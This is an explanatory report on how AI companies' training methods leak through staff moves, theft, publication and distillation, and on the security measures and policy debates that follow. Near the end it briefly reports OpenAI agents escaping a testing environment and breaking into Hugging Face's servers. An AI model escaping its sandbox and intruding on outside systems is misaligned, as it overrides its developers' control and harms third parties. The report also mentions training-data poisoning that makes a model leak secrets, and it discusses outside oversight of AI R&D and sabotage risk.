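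Experiments avoid some of the guesswork about what companies did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The speedrun is also a kind of experiment, because its rules fix the data and nearly fix the model's size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on prices.

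| Source | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Speedrun records, with the same data throughout | 1.6-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Retrained designs, extrapolated to large runs | 2.2-fold |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | 3-fold |
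| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Computing needed for the same test scores | 6-fold |
| MIRI | Least computing yet for each level of ability | 60-fold |

Ho's best guess is about tenfold, and he gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He tries to include reinforcement learning and other post-training, which most estimates largely miss because companies publish little about how much computing post-training uses.

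*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from needing about 6 times less computing in small experiments to 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. The estimate for the largest runs is uncertain because it extends these results by a factor of about 100,000. If the estimate is right, much of the yearly gain comes from using more chips on well-known ideas, and a thief would lack chips more than secrets.

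Ho thinks better data also accounts for a large part of the gain. Gundlach gives more credit to better use of data, such as training on more text instead of repeating the same text many times. Know-how about data is mostly pipeline work, which is harder to reveal in a sentence. Neither explanation accounts for all the numbers. A rival whose methods are two years out of date would need about two and a half times as much computing power as the leader at Gundlach's rate, and a hundred times as much at Ho's.

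## How AI training know-how gets out

Training know-how can leave an AI company with its staff, in conversation, in stolen files, in published reports or through the company's products. Rivals can also discover the same methods independently. The evidence about these routes is uneven because prosecutors can count stolen documents, but hardly anyone records what researchers remember or say in conversation.

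### What worried the experts

RAND based much of its study on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, which ten experts attended in person and ten remotely. It also interviewed eight experts individually. RAND listed 44 ways to get hold of an AI company's methods without permission. It took 38 from its earlier study of how thieves might steal model weights and added six that matter more for methods, mostly because people can pass a method on by describing or showing it. Five of the six work even if nobody copies a file: former employees, questioning by someone who hides their purpose, surveillance from outside a building, devices hidden inside it, and a glance over somebody's shoulder. The sixth is poisoned training data that later makes a model leak secrets.

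The experts judged which routes were feasible for five classes of attacker. The weakest was one person with a little security experience, a few days and $1,000, and the strongest was a state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The experts worried most about human routes, including recruited insiders, careless talk and departing staff. They thought even the weakest attacker could exploit former employees, deceived staff, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, routes that depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

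Each expert answered yes or no for each route, and RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score means that most experts thought a route was possible. The scores don't measure how often anyone uses a route or how much a rival would learn from it. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how secrets leak than which leaks would help a competitor.

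The experts' backgrounds also affected some of their answers. Those from intelligence mostly considered soundproofed and shielded buildings essential against a hostile state, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were necessary or worth the money. The worry about insiders is more credible because the experts overwhelmingly agreed on it. RAND describes its list as incomplete. The list also covers only unauthorised routes, so it leaves out what companies choose to publish and what rivals discover independently.

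### Changing jobs and talking shop

A researcher who joins a rival company brings everything they remember. They can pass on a short idea on their first day, and an engineer who helped write a training pipeline can build another without repeating the mistakes in the first. RAND's analysts noted that knowing what does not work is important, which is partly why Soviet planners valued the stolen radar papers.

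Moving is probably easier for an AI researcher than it was for the German scientists whom the Allies recruited after the war. French officials feared that a scientist who moved alone would become "sterile" without colleagues. Someone who goes from one leading AI company to another finds similar chips and software, and colleagues who already understand most of the problems. Some people also move together. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had worked on GPT-3.

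In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on protecting AI systems from theft, Miles Brundage assumes that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them. This is an insider's impression, since he used to work on policy at OpenAI, and he gives no count of moves or secrets. Counting moves would reveal little about leaks, because it would not distinguish a researcher who revealed a former employer's methods from one who was simply good at the job. RAND also points out that former employees might not recognise that something they know is proprietary.

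People reveal less know-how in conversation than they bring to a new job, but conversation can reach more people. Intelligence officers use a technique called elicitation, steering an apparently innocent conversation so that the other person volunteers information. RAND considers AI researchers unusually exposed to it because their field values open discussion and they often meet at conferences, at dinners and online. They also may not know which technical details their employer would let them publish.

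RAND gives no example of an AI company losing a secret through elicitation. That is weak evidence that it is rare, because the target does not notice and the questioner has no reason to tell anyone. Collins could trace how the laser technique spread because scientists at the laboratories that had built the laser were willing to describe their visits and telephone calls to him. AI companies have little reason to allow such interviews.

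### Files and the courts

The court cases mostly concern people accused of copying files, since copying can leave a record for a court to examine. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes a common pattern in recent disputes. An employee allegedly takes secrets about a model in the last days of a job, hides the copying and goes straight to a competitor.

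The best-known criminal case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed a plan to replicate and upgrade Google's large-scale computing platform for China's needs, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

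A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had stolen thousands of pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. The theft convictions stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

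Ding took codified knowledge, but apparently not training recipes. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) says that the documents concerned AI chip technology. These documents could help a company build and run the machines needed for training, a large part of the work, but would not show it how to choose data or set a learning rate. RAND's one example of the risk from former employees is evidently this case, though it does not name Ding, so that example also involves uploaded files rather than know-how that an employee remembered.

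In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. It also claimed that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had disclosed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and permanently dismissed a revised version in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he had disclosed any in the presentation.

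Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The ruling was about whether xAI's complaint was good enough to proceed, so no trial tested what its former staff took or said. The presentation shows how hard such a claim is to prove, because a company that asks candidates to describe their work will probably hear something about a rival's methods, and the rival won't be there to know what was said.

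Intruders can also try to steal the same files. The code for a 50,000-line pipeline, at 40 characters a line, takes up about two megabytes. A trillion-weight model's weights take up a million times as much, so a thief can remove the code much faster and with much less risk that anyone will notice the traffic. The code also exists in more places. RAND lists researchers' local copies, abandoned experiments, chat logs, shared documents and drafts of papers. It also warns that research teams often put convenience and collaboration ahead of prompt software updates.

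In one count that RAND cites, 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers saved to GitHub, the code-sharing site, exposed a password or similar secret. The available figures on carelessness, including this one, are not specific to AI companies. Successful intruders usually try to stay hidden, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how common this kind of theft is. AI assistants and agents with broad access to a company's code are a newer route for leaks, because they may show employees restricted material that those employees could not open directly.

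### What developers publish

Publication reaches everybody at once, but it reveals only what the developer chooses to write down. DeepSeek did the most to make detailed reports a subject of public argument. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model described the model's design, its training and the computing used for the final run. In January 2025 it published a paper on R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The paper explained how DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to get this behaviour, and described two other approaches that had not worked for it. Developers seldom publish their failed experiments, and a rival who reads about them can avoid repeating them.

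RAND notes that the two models matched leading American ones on several tests, although DeepSeek reportedly used about a tenth of the computing power and money. RAND attributes this efficiency at least partly to better methods. Other developers adopted DeepSeek's methods, including Reflection AI, which used them for Beam. That know-how went from China to the United States without Reflection AI needing to hire away staff or steal anything.

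Türkoğlu found that most reports on open-weight models say too little about the training data for others to recreate it. A published report helps other AI developers most, especially those who have already run into the problem it solves.

### What a released model gives away

Customers can also learn something about a company's methods by using its product. RAND says that outsiders may be able to work out part of a model's design from its test scores, answers and response speed. Some training tricks leave no visible sign, but others are obvious, such as RAND's example of the idea of a reasoning model, which spends more computing on a question by writing out intermediate steps. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, rivals learned that the approach worked before they knew how OpenAI had done it.

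Outsiders can extract a small part of a model by asking it a great many questions. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered the table of numbers that some OpenAI models use to convert between word fragments and their internal calculations. The table is a result of training and does not reveal how the model was trained. In RAND's earlier study of model weights, experts disagreed widely about whether anybody could extract much more this way.

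### Distillation

A developer can distil a model without knowing how it works. The developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains a "student" model on them in the usual way.

A small number of answers from one AI model can help improve another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve an existing model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba had already done the expensive part of the training, and the o1 answers added particular skills.

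American companies began to describe distillation of their models as an organised campaign in early 2026. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the mathematical, scientific and programming text that Reflection AI used to train Beam. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could supply a great deal of material for the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

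On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies claimed that distillation of American models formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate and common technique, but objected to the scale of the companies' distillation and to their use of disguised accounts to break the providers' rules.

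The advisory gives unusual detail on who used which model, alleging that Moonshot distilled 18 American models and that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models.

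The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign, which began in late 2024, helped train its most famous models, V3 and R1. The case is weaker for the original versions of those models, because DeepSeek released V3 that December and R1 in January 2025, and most of the American models on the agencies' list came out later, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those later models could have helped with updated versions, but only some of the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough to have helped with the originals.

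The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but they did not offer their own estimate. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The answers themselves may have cost little, though the American research behind them probably cost far more. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for a strong model in 2025, 16 billion tokens would cost $240,000.

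The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. An American official told Reuters that they made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

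It is harder to tell how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The same official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main cause, American restrictions on chip sales may still be working and China is getting round them, but if the main cause is Chinese engineering, the restrictions have achieved less than their supporters hoped.

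Reuters partly supports the more modest view, noting that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Brundage thought in early 2025 that people sometimes overstated the effect of distillation. He had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek distilled o1 to make R1, and R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models on various tests. Reflection AI's use of DeepSeek's design is also good evidence that DeepSeek had engineering worth copying.

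But if Anthropic's figures are right, Chinese developers would hardly have put so much effort into distillation unless it made much difference. Distillation probably matters most for the skills that developers add after pretraining, and less for the design and efficiency of the underlying model. Blocking it would help show how much it matters. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as providers got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If providers block most distillation and Chinese models still keep pace, distillation was not the main cause of their progress.

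The distiller learns what the teacher model does, but very little about how its developer trained it. The teacher's answers reveal the most about method when they include its reasoning, which is why the agencies accused DeepSeek of prompting models to narrate their steps. A student model trained on such steps can learn a way of solving problems, but its developer still does not learn how the American company trained its model to solve them. That may be why MiniMax moved so quickly to a new Claude model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

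Distillation is more than copying a product, because examples of good answers are among the most expensive things a developer needs. A rival that gets these examples from a finished model can do without some of the know-how for producing them, though it never learns that know-how.

### Finding the same method

Rivals can also reach a method independently, as Soviet and Japanese engineers did with the cavity magnetron. Brundage notes that DeepSeek's R1 paper showed an approach similar to the one OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier. Both used reinforcement learning to produce longer and longer chains of reasoning. OpenAI had not published its recipe, and it showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek could have figured out the rest from published research and the knowledge that the approach worked.

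It is plausible that training know-how often leaks between AI companies, but this is hard to prove. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs. A researcher may also have heard a useful detail from a friend at another company. Brundage thought in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. Frequent leaks would keep leads that short, but so would several capable teams working on the same problems with similar tools, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening.

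The more companies look for a training trick, the more likely it is that another one will find it on its own. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance each month of finding a particular trick. One rival's chance of finding it within six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. If five such rivals work independently, the chance that at least one finds it in that time is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The 10 percent is invented, and real companies read the same papers, so their chances are not independent. But the calculation shows why a secret can be reasonably safe from any particular competitor and still unlikely to stay with one company for long. RAND says that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

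Another company may find the same trick independently, then publish it, have it stolen or have staff leave with it. The company that found it first cannot prevent this, and may not know that anyone else has the trick.

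## Ways to protect AI training know-how and what they cost

A company can make its knowledge harder to steal or leak accidentally, but it cannot stop rivals from discovering a method independently. Most of these protections also make it harder for its researchers to work together. RAND describes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. It does not recommend a level, and leaves companies to decide which methods are worth protecting and against whom.

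### Five levels of protection

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and those RAND's earlier study recommended for model weights at the same level. A company can choose different levels for weights and methods. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thought thieves mainly wanted the weights. RAND does not match measures to kinds of method, because the same training recipe can exist in code, in documents and in its developers' memory, and a thief needs only one of these.

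| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders | Hardly any |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted disks, access by job role, exit procedures for leavers | Slight |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
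| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, travel rules | Changes how the company works |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion and a state's resources | Isolated sites, vetted staff, no remote work | Security takes priority over convenience and over keeping systems running |

The first two levels are mostly good computer security, and RAND thinks many AI developers may already have them. At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it, but without formal boundaries. The company also trains staff in security, protects whistleblowers, and controls which of its methods appear in its models' training data.

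Security measures begin to hamper daily research at level 3. Staff label documents by sensitivity, and the company divides its secret work into named compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement. Researchers can't work on their own laptops or plug in removable drives, and software restricts copying and screenshots. The company screens recruits, makes spot checks and looks for unusual behaviour on its systems, because one knowledgeable employee can give away a whole method. RAND compares these measures with what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

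Level 4 restricts employees' private lives. They have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and let the company review their publications. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards screen them when they leave secure areas. They must also take holidays, partly because irregularities can come to light while the usual person is away. The company can plant false information to help trace a leak. The operating system enforces the compartments, so even an administrator in one cannot open files in another. A spy placed by a foreign state should therefore see only one area of the company's research.

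This level also rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. An AI company can instead run its own model inside the secure network, but it would have to stop the assistant from showing people code from compartments they do not belong to.

At level 5, the most sensitive work takes place at physically hardened sites with no outside connection, and some staff might live there. Employees need a government clearance or equivalent. Nobody can belong to more than one of the top compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers. Building such sites and vetting staff can take years and would probably need a government's help. Even then, RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim such a system would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

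### What compartments cost

The experts RAND consulted agreed that methods need compartmentalization, which RAND treats as the main principle at every level from 2 upwards. Suppose that each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a given secret in a year. If 1,000 people know the secret, the chance that it leaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If only 100 people know it, the chance is about 10 percent. A company that divides ten secrets among ten groups of 100 still has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one, but each leaker can give away only one. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and real leakers do not act at random, but the calculation shows that compartments reduce the size of a loss much more than its likelihood.

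Some stages of training would be fairly easy to separate. The best learning rate depends on how much text the model will see, so the people who choose the text have to tell the people who set the rate how many tokens there are, but not how they filtered the web pages. If the finished model were weak at mathematics, however, someone would need to see the filters, the settings and the later training to work out which had caused it.

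RAND acknowledges that separating staff at level 5 is especially difficult in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brundage adds that with compartments, fewer people look at each problem, which could slow progress. The physicists who kept Fermi's carbon measurement secret in 1940 made a similar sacrifice without knowing who would later need the figure.

The experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 should contain. They argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. Few denied that strong security was needed or that it was expensive. The disagreement was about whether the benefit justified the expense in a particular company.

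Nobody in this argument had good figures. Only one of the experts was an AI researcher, so the group could say more about whether a measure would stop a thief than about how many good ideas would be lost because of it.

### Law, contracts and borders

Companies and governments can also use trade secret law. It protects only methods that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so RAND's lower security levels are probably worth having for legal reasons alone. But courts act only after a leak, and they need evidence. Prosecutors used Google's files to convict Linwei Ding, whereas xAI could not show that its former engineer had disclosed anything when he gave a presentation to OpenAI.

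A company can instead try to delay a departing researcher's move to a rival. During a long notice period, the company keeps paying the researcher but can withhold new information. A non-compete clause forbids work for a rival for a set time. Both give the researcher's knowledge time to go out of date. If methods improve threefold a year, the methods a researcher remembers after six months away need about 1.7 times as much computing as the latest ones. But an idea that nobody else has found in the meantime would keep its full value, and so would the researcher's judgement about which experiments to run.

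Non-compete clauses burden researchers as well as companies, and they may discourage people from joining. They are also of limited use to companies based in San Francisco, because California has long refused to enforce them against ordinary employees.

Withholding publication is cheaper, and companies began doing it without any government order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading American laboratories had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier and had then stopped. He expected the gap between them and everyone else to widen as a result. Withholding publication does not protect a method from competitors who hire the company's staff or distil its models. The company also loses the help of outside researchers who might have found mistakes or improved the method.

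Governments can restrict exports of technology, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue for tighter chip controls. They propose licences that record where each chip goes, inspections, and chips that switch themselves off in the wrong country. They point out that governments can control chips directly because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects.

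An export control on training methods would need different enforcement from one on chips, because inspectors can count chips in a warehouse but can't track every conversation in which one colleague explains a learning-rate rule to another. A serious control would have to treat telling a foreign colleague about a method as an export. Hendrycks and colleagues say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, so such a rule would divide research teams by nationality.

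Travel is a smaller problem but harder to dismiss. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher at an American company who visits an adversarial country, where officials demand confidential ideas before letting the person leave. A company can forbid such trips, as RAND's level 4 implies, and a state can do so on a larger scale. But many researchers have parents and friends in the countries that security officers worry about, and a ban would give them a reason to work elsewhere.

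Governments can also help companies vet staff and defend against foreign hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that American companies avoid rigorous background checks for fear of breaking discrimination law, and the paper calls for the rules to be changed. It also calls for intelligence agencies to tell companies more about how foreign hackers work.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

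Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for going much further. He thought American companies would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, and that the methods for building it deserved the same protection as designs for bombers and submarines. He compared the companies' actual security to that of a random startup. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers, and outsiders could learn a good deal at parties in San Francisco or by looking through office windows.

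By his rough estimate, better methods reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. A two-year lead in methods would then be worth ten times as much computing power (3.2 × 3.2), and a four-year lead a hundred times as much. He thought that American chip restrictions raised computing costs for Chinese companies perhaps threefold, and that leaks of methods were giving away an advantage of about the same size.

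His remedy included data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material, intense vetting and constant monitoring. Several people would have to sign off before any code ran. He thought only a government could provide all this, because a company cannot threaten to imprison people for leaking or match the expertise of the National Security Agency. A security expert had told him that even after a crash effort by private companies, China could probably steal the finished model if that were its top priority.

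Aschenbrenner argued that better security was worth the slowdown it would cause. If every American laboratory accepted a 10 percent slowdown, the country would progress at 90 percent of the old speed and keep its edge. Without security, rivals would steal everything at once, leaving it with no edge. A single company has little reason to slow down alone, so he thought the national interest required all of them to do it. He also thought tightening security gradually would be less painful than doing it all at once in a crisis.

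The comparison depends on its two extreme assumptions, as a simple formula shows:

edge = research speed × share of new methods that stay secret

With his numbers, the edge is 0.9 × 1 with security and 1 × 0 without it. If half of new methods already stay secret and strict security would raise this to three quarters, the edge without security is 0.5. With security, it is 0.68 if research slows by 10 percent but only 0.38 if research slows by half. The case for a lockdown is therefore strong when leaks are heavy or security slows research little, but in this second example it fails if security halves the speed of research. Nobody has measured how much leaks or how much security slows research. The formula also ignores rivals' own discoveries, which make secrecy less valuable.

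In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and the public evidence does not settle whether he was right, partly because a successful theft would probably not have become public. Chinese developers caught up quickly on reasoning models, but published research, distillation and their own engineering can explain much of that.

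He also mentioned quantitative trading firms, whose staff told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. The firms keep their secrets anyway, which is good evidence that a secret can be kept even if it is short enough to say aloud. But AI researchers still meet and talk as members of an open field, whereas traders never had a tradition of publishing.

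### Protecting the weights instead

Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He understands the view, since a company that slowed its research by 50 percent, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor, would not survive in a market where the leaders are months apart. Requiring security clearances for everyone would remove many of the non-citizens the companies depend on.

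He rejects the conclusion because it treats everything a company owns alike. Weights are large, and hardly anyone needs direct access to them, even inside the company, so a data centre can limit how fast data leaves and let staff use the model without copying it. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 23 days. Copying out the two megabytes of code in a 50,000-line training pipeline would take two seconds, so the limit would not protect the method.

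Brundage therefore suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, since a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. He would protect some of them for a time and focus mainly on protecting weights. He points out that the secrets are valuable only to someone with chips to use them on, and that governments can control chips. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared security tools so that no company has to bear the cost alone.

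His approach looks weakest against a rival state that already has plenty of chips and good engineers, because it could use a stolen method at once. Aschenbrenner also thinks that although many employees may need the basic idea of a breakthrough, probably only dozens need to know exactly how to implement it, few enough for a company to vet and monitor closely. That is plausible for a new training trick but less so for a pipeline that hundreds of engineers use, and RAND notes that companies often have to share techniques widely before they are useful.

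But Brundage and RAND mostly agree on the cheaper measures. He says ordinary security is critical for every leading company, and RAND's second security level would cost little. They disagree mainly about levels 4 and 5, where his warning about researchers leaving is hardest to answer.

### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately propose weaker security than Aschenbrenner does. They consider security that could withstand a superpower implausible, and would defend against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, almost exactly the attackers RAND lists for its level 3. They argue that closing off every route for a superpower's spies could take years, and would mean driving out Chinese staff and moving everyone else to an isolated site. The Chinese researchers would take their talent abroad.

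They also think theft by a rival government is less dangerous than publication of a model's weights. Nobody could withdraw the published weights of a model that could help make biological weapons, and terrorists are much more likely than governments to use such weapons.

Their larger strategy even relies on some spying. They expect the great powers to deter one another from a reckless dash for much more powerful AI by threatening to sabotage any such project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attacks on data centres. A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, so a heavily fortified one would alarm its rivals. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this leaves a narrow range of acceptable security. Companies would need enough to keep their systems from terrorists, but not so much that other governments could no longer see their work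 or interfere with it. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, doubt that the balance would stay stable.

The best answer to Hendrycks and colleagues is that a company can aim for security between what stops terrorists and what would stop a superpower's greatest effort. RAND estimates that the strongest states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, costing up to $10 million apiece, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company that stopped most of the standard operations would force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations on each secret or go without it. That protection would be valuable for a method that rivals would find within a year anyway.

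A second weakness is that their argument fits weights better than methods. Terrorists would get little from a training recipe, and the most likely user of stolen know-how is the kind of superpower that Hendrycks and colleagues no longer try to keep out. They accept this because they would rather have rivals compete over chips and drones than have one country try to be the only one with capable AI. Aschenbrenner would reply that a lead of one or two years gives a country time to make its AI safe, while a lead of one or two months leads to a dangerous race. But a lead makes AI safer only if the country that holds it slows down to use it, and neither side can guarantee that.

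### What secrecy hides from outsiders

Secrecy that keeps a method from rivals can also keep evidence from the public. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Forecasting AI Futures post on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's explanation for the model's unusually large jump in ability. Anthropic, which announced the model in 2026, attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, not to AI doing the research, and said it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

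That autumn METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. This matters to the public because AI that speeds up its own development could advance too quickly for the people responsible for checking it to keep up.

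Readers could see the conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some cuts hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

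Anthropic's reason is serious. Evidence about why a company's research has sped up may well consist of the methods that sped it up, and publishing them would help every competitor do the same, including careless ones. Anthropic also gave METR far more than trade secret law would require it to show an outsider, and METR said it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk.

The redactions still leave a gap, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they cannot see it. METR does not take payment for its work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, so it depends on their goodwill for the next assessment. This does not show that METR is biased, but it is a reason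 to want a second opinion.

An outsider with private access can add detail that a public report leaves out. Anthropic's public report, issued in August, said AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a fuller private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

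That caveat seems unlikely to have helped a rival train a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Without the private version, outsiders would have had much less reason to question the public one. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had similarly given METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

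This kind of access requires employees to discuss confidential work with outsiders, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how risky that can be. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

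OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called these a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what the researchers had shared or with whom.

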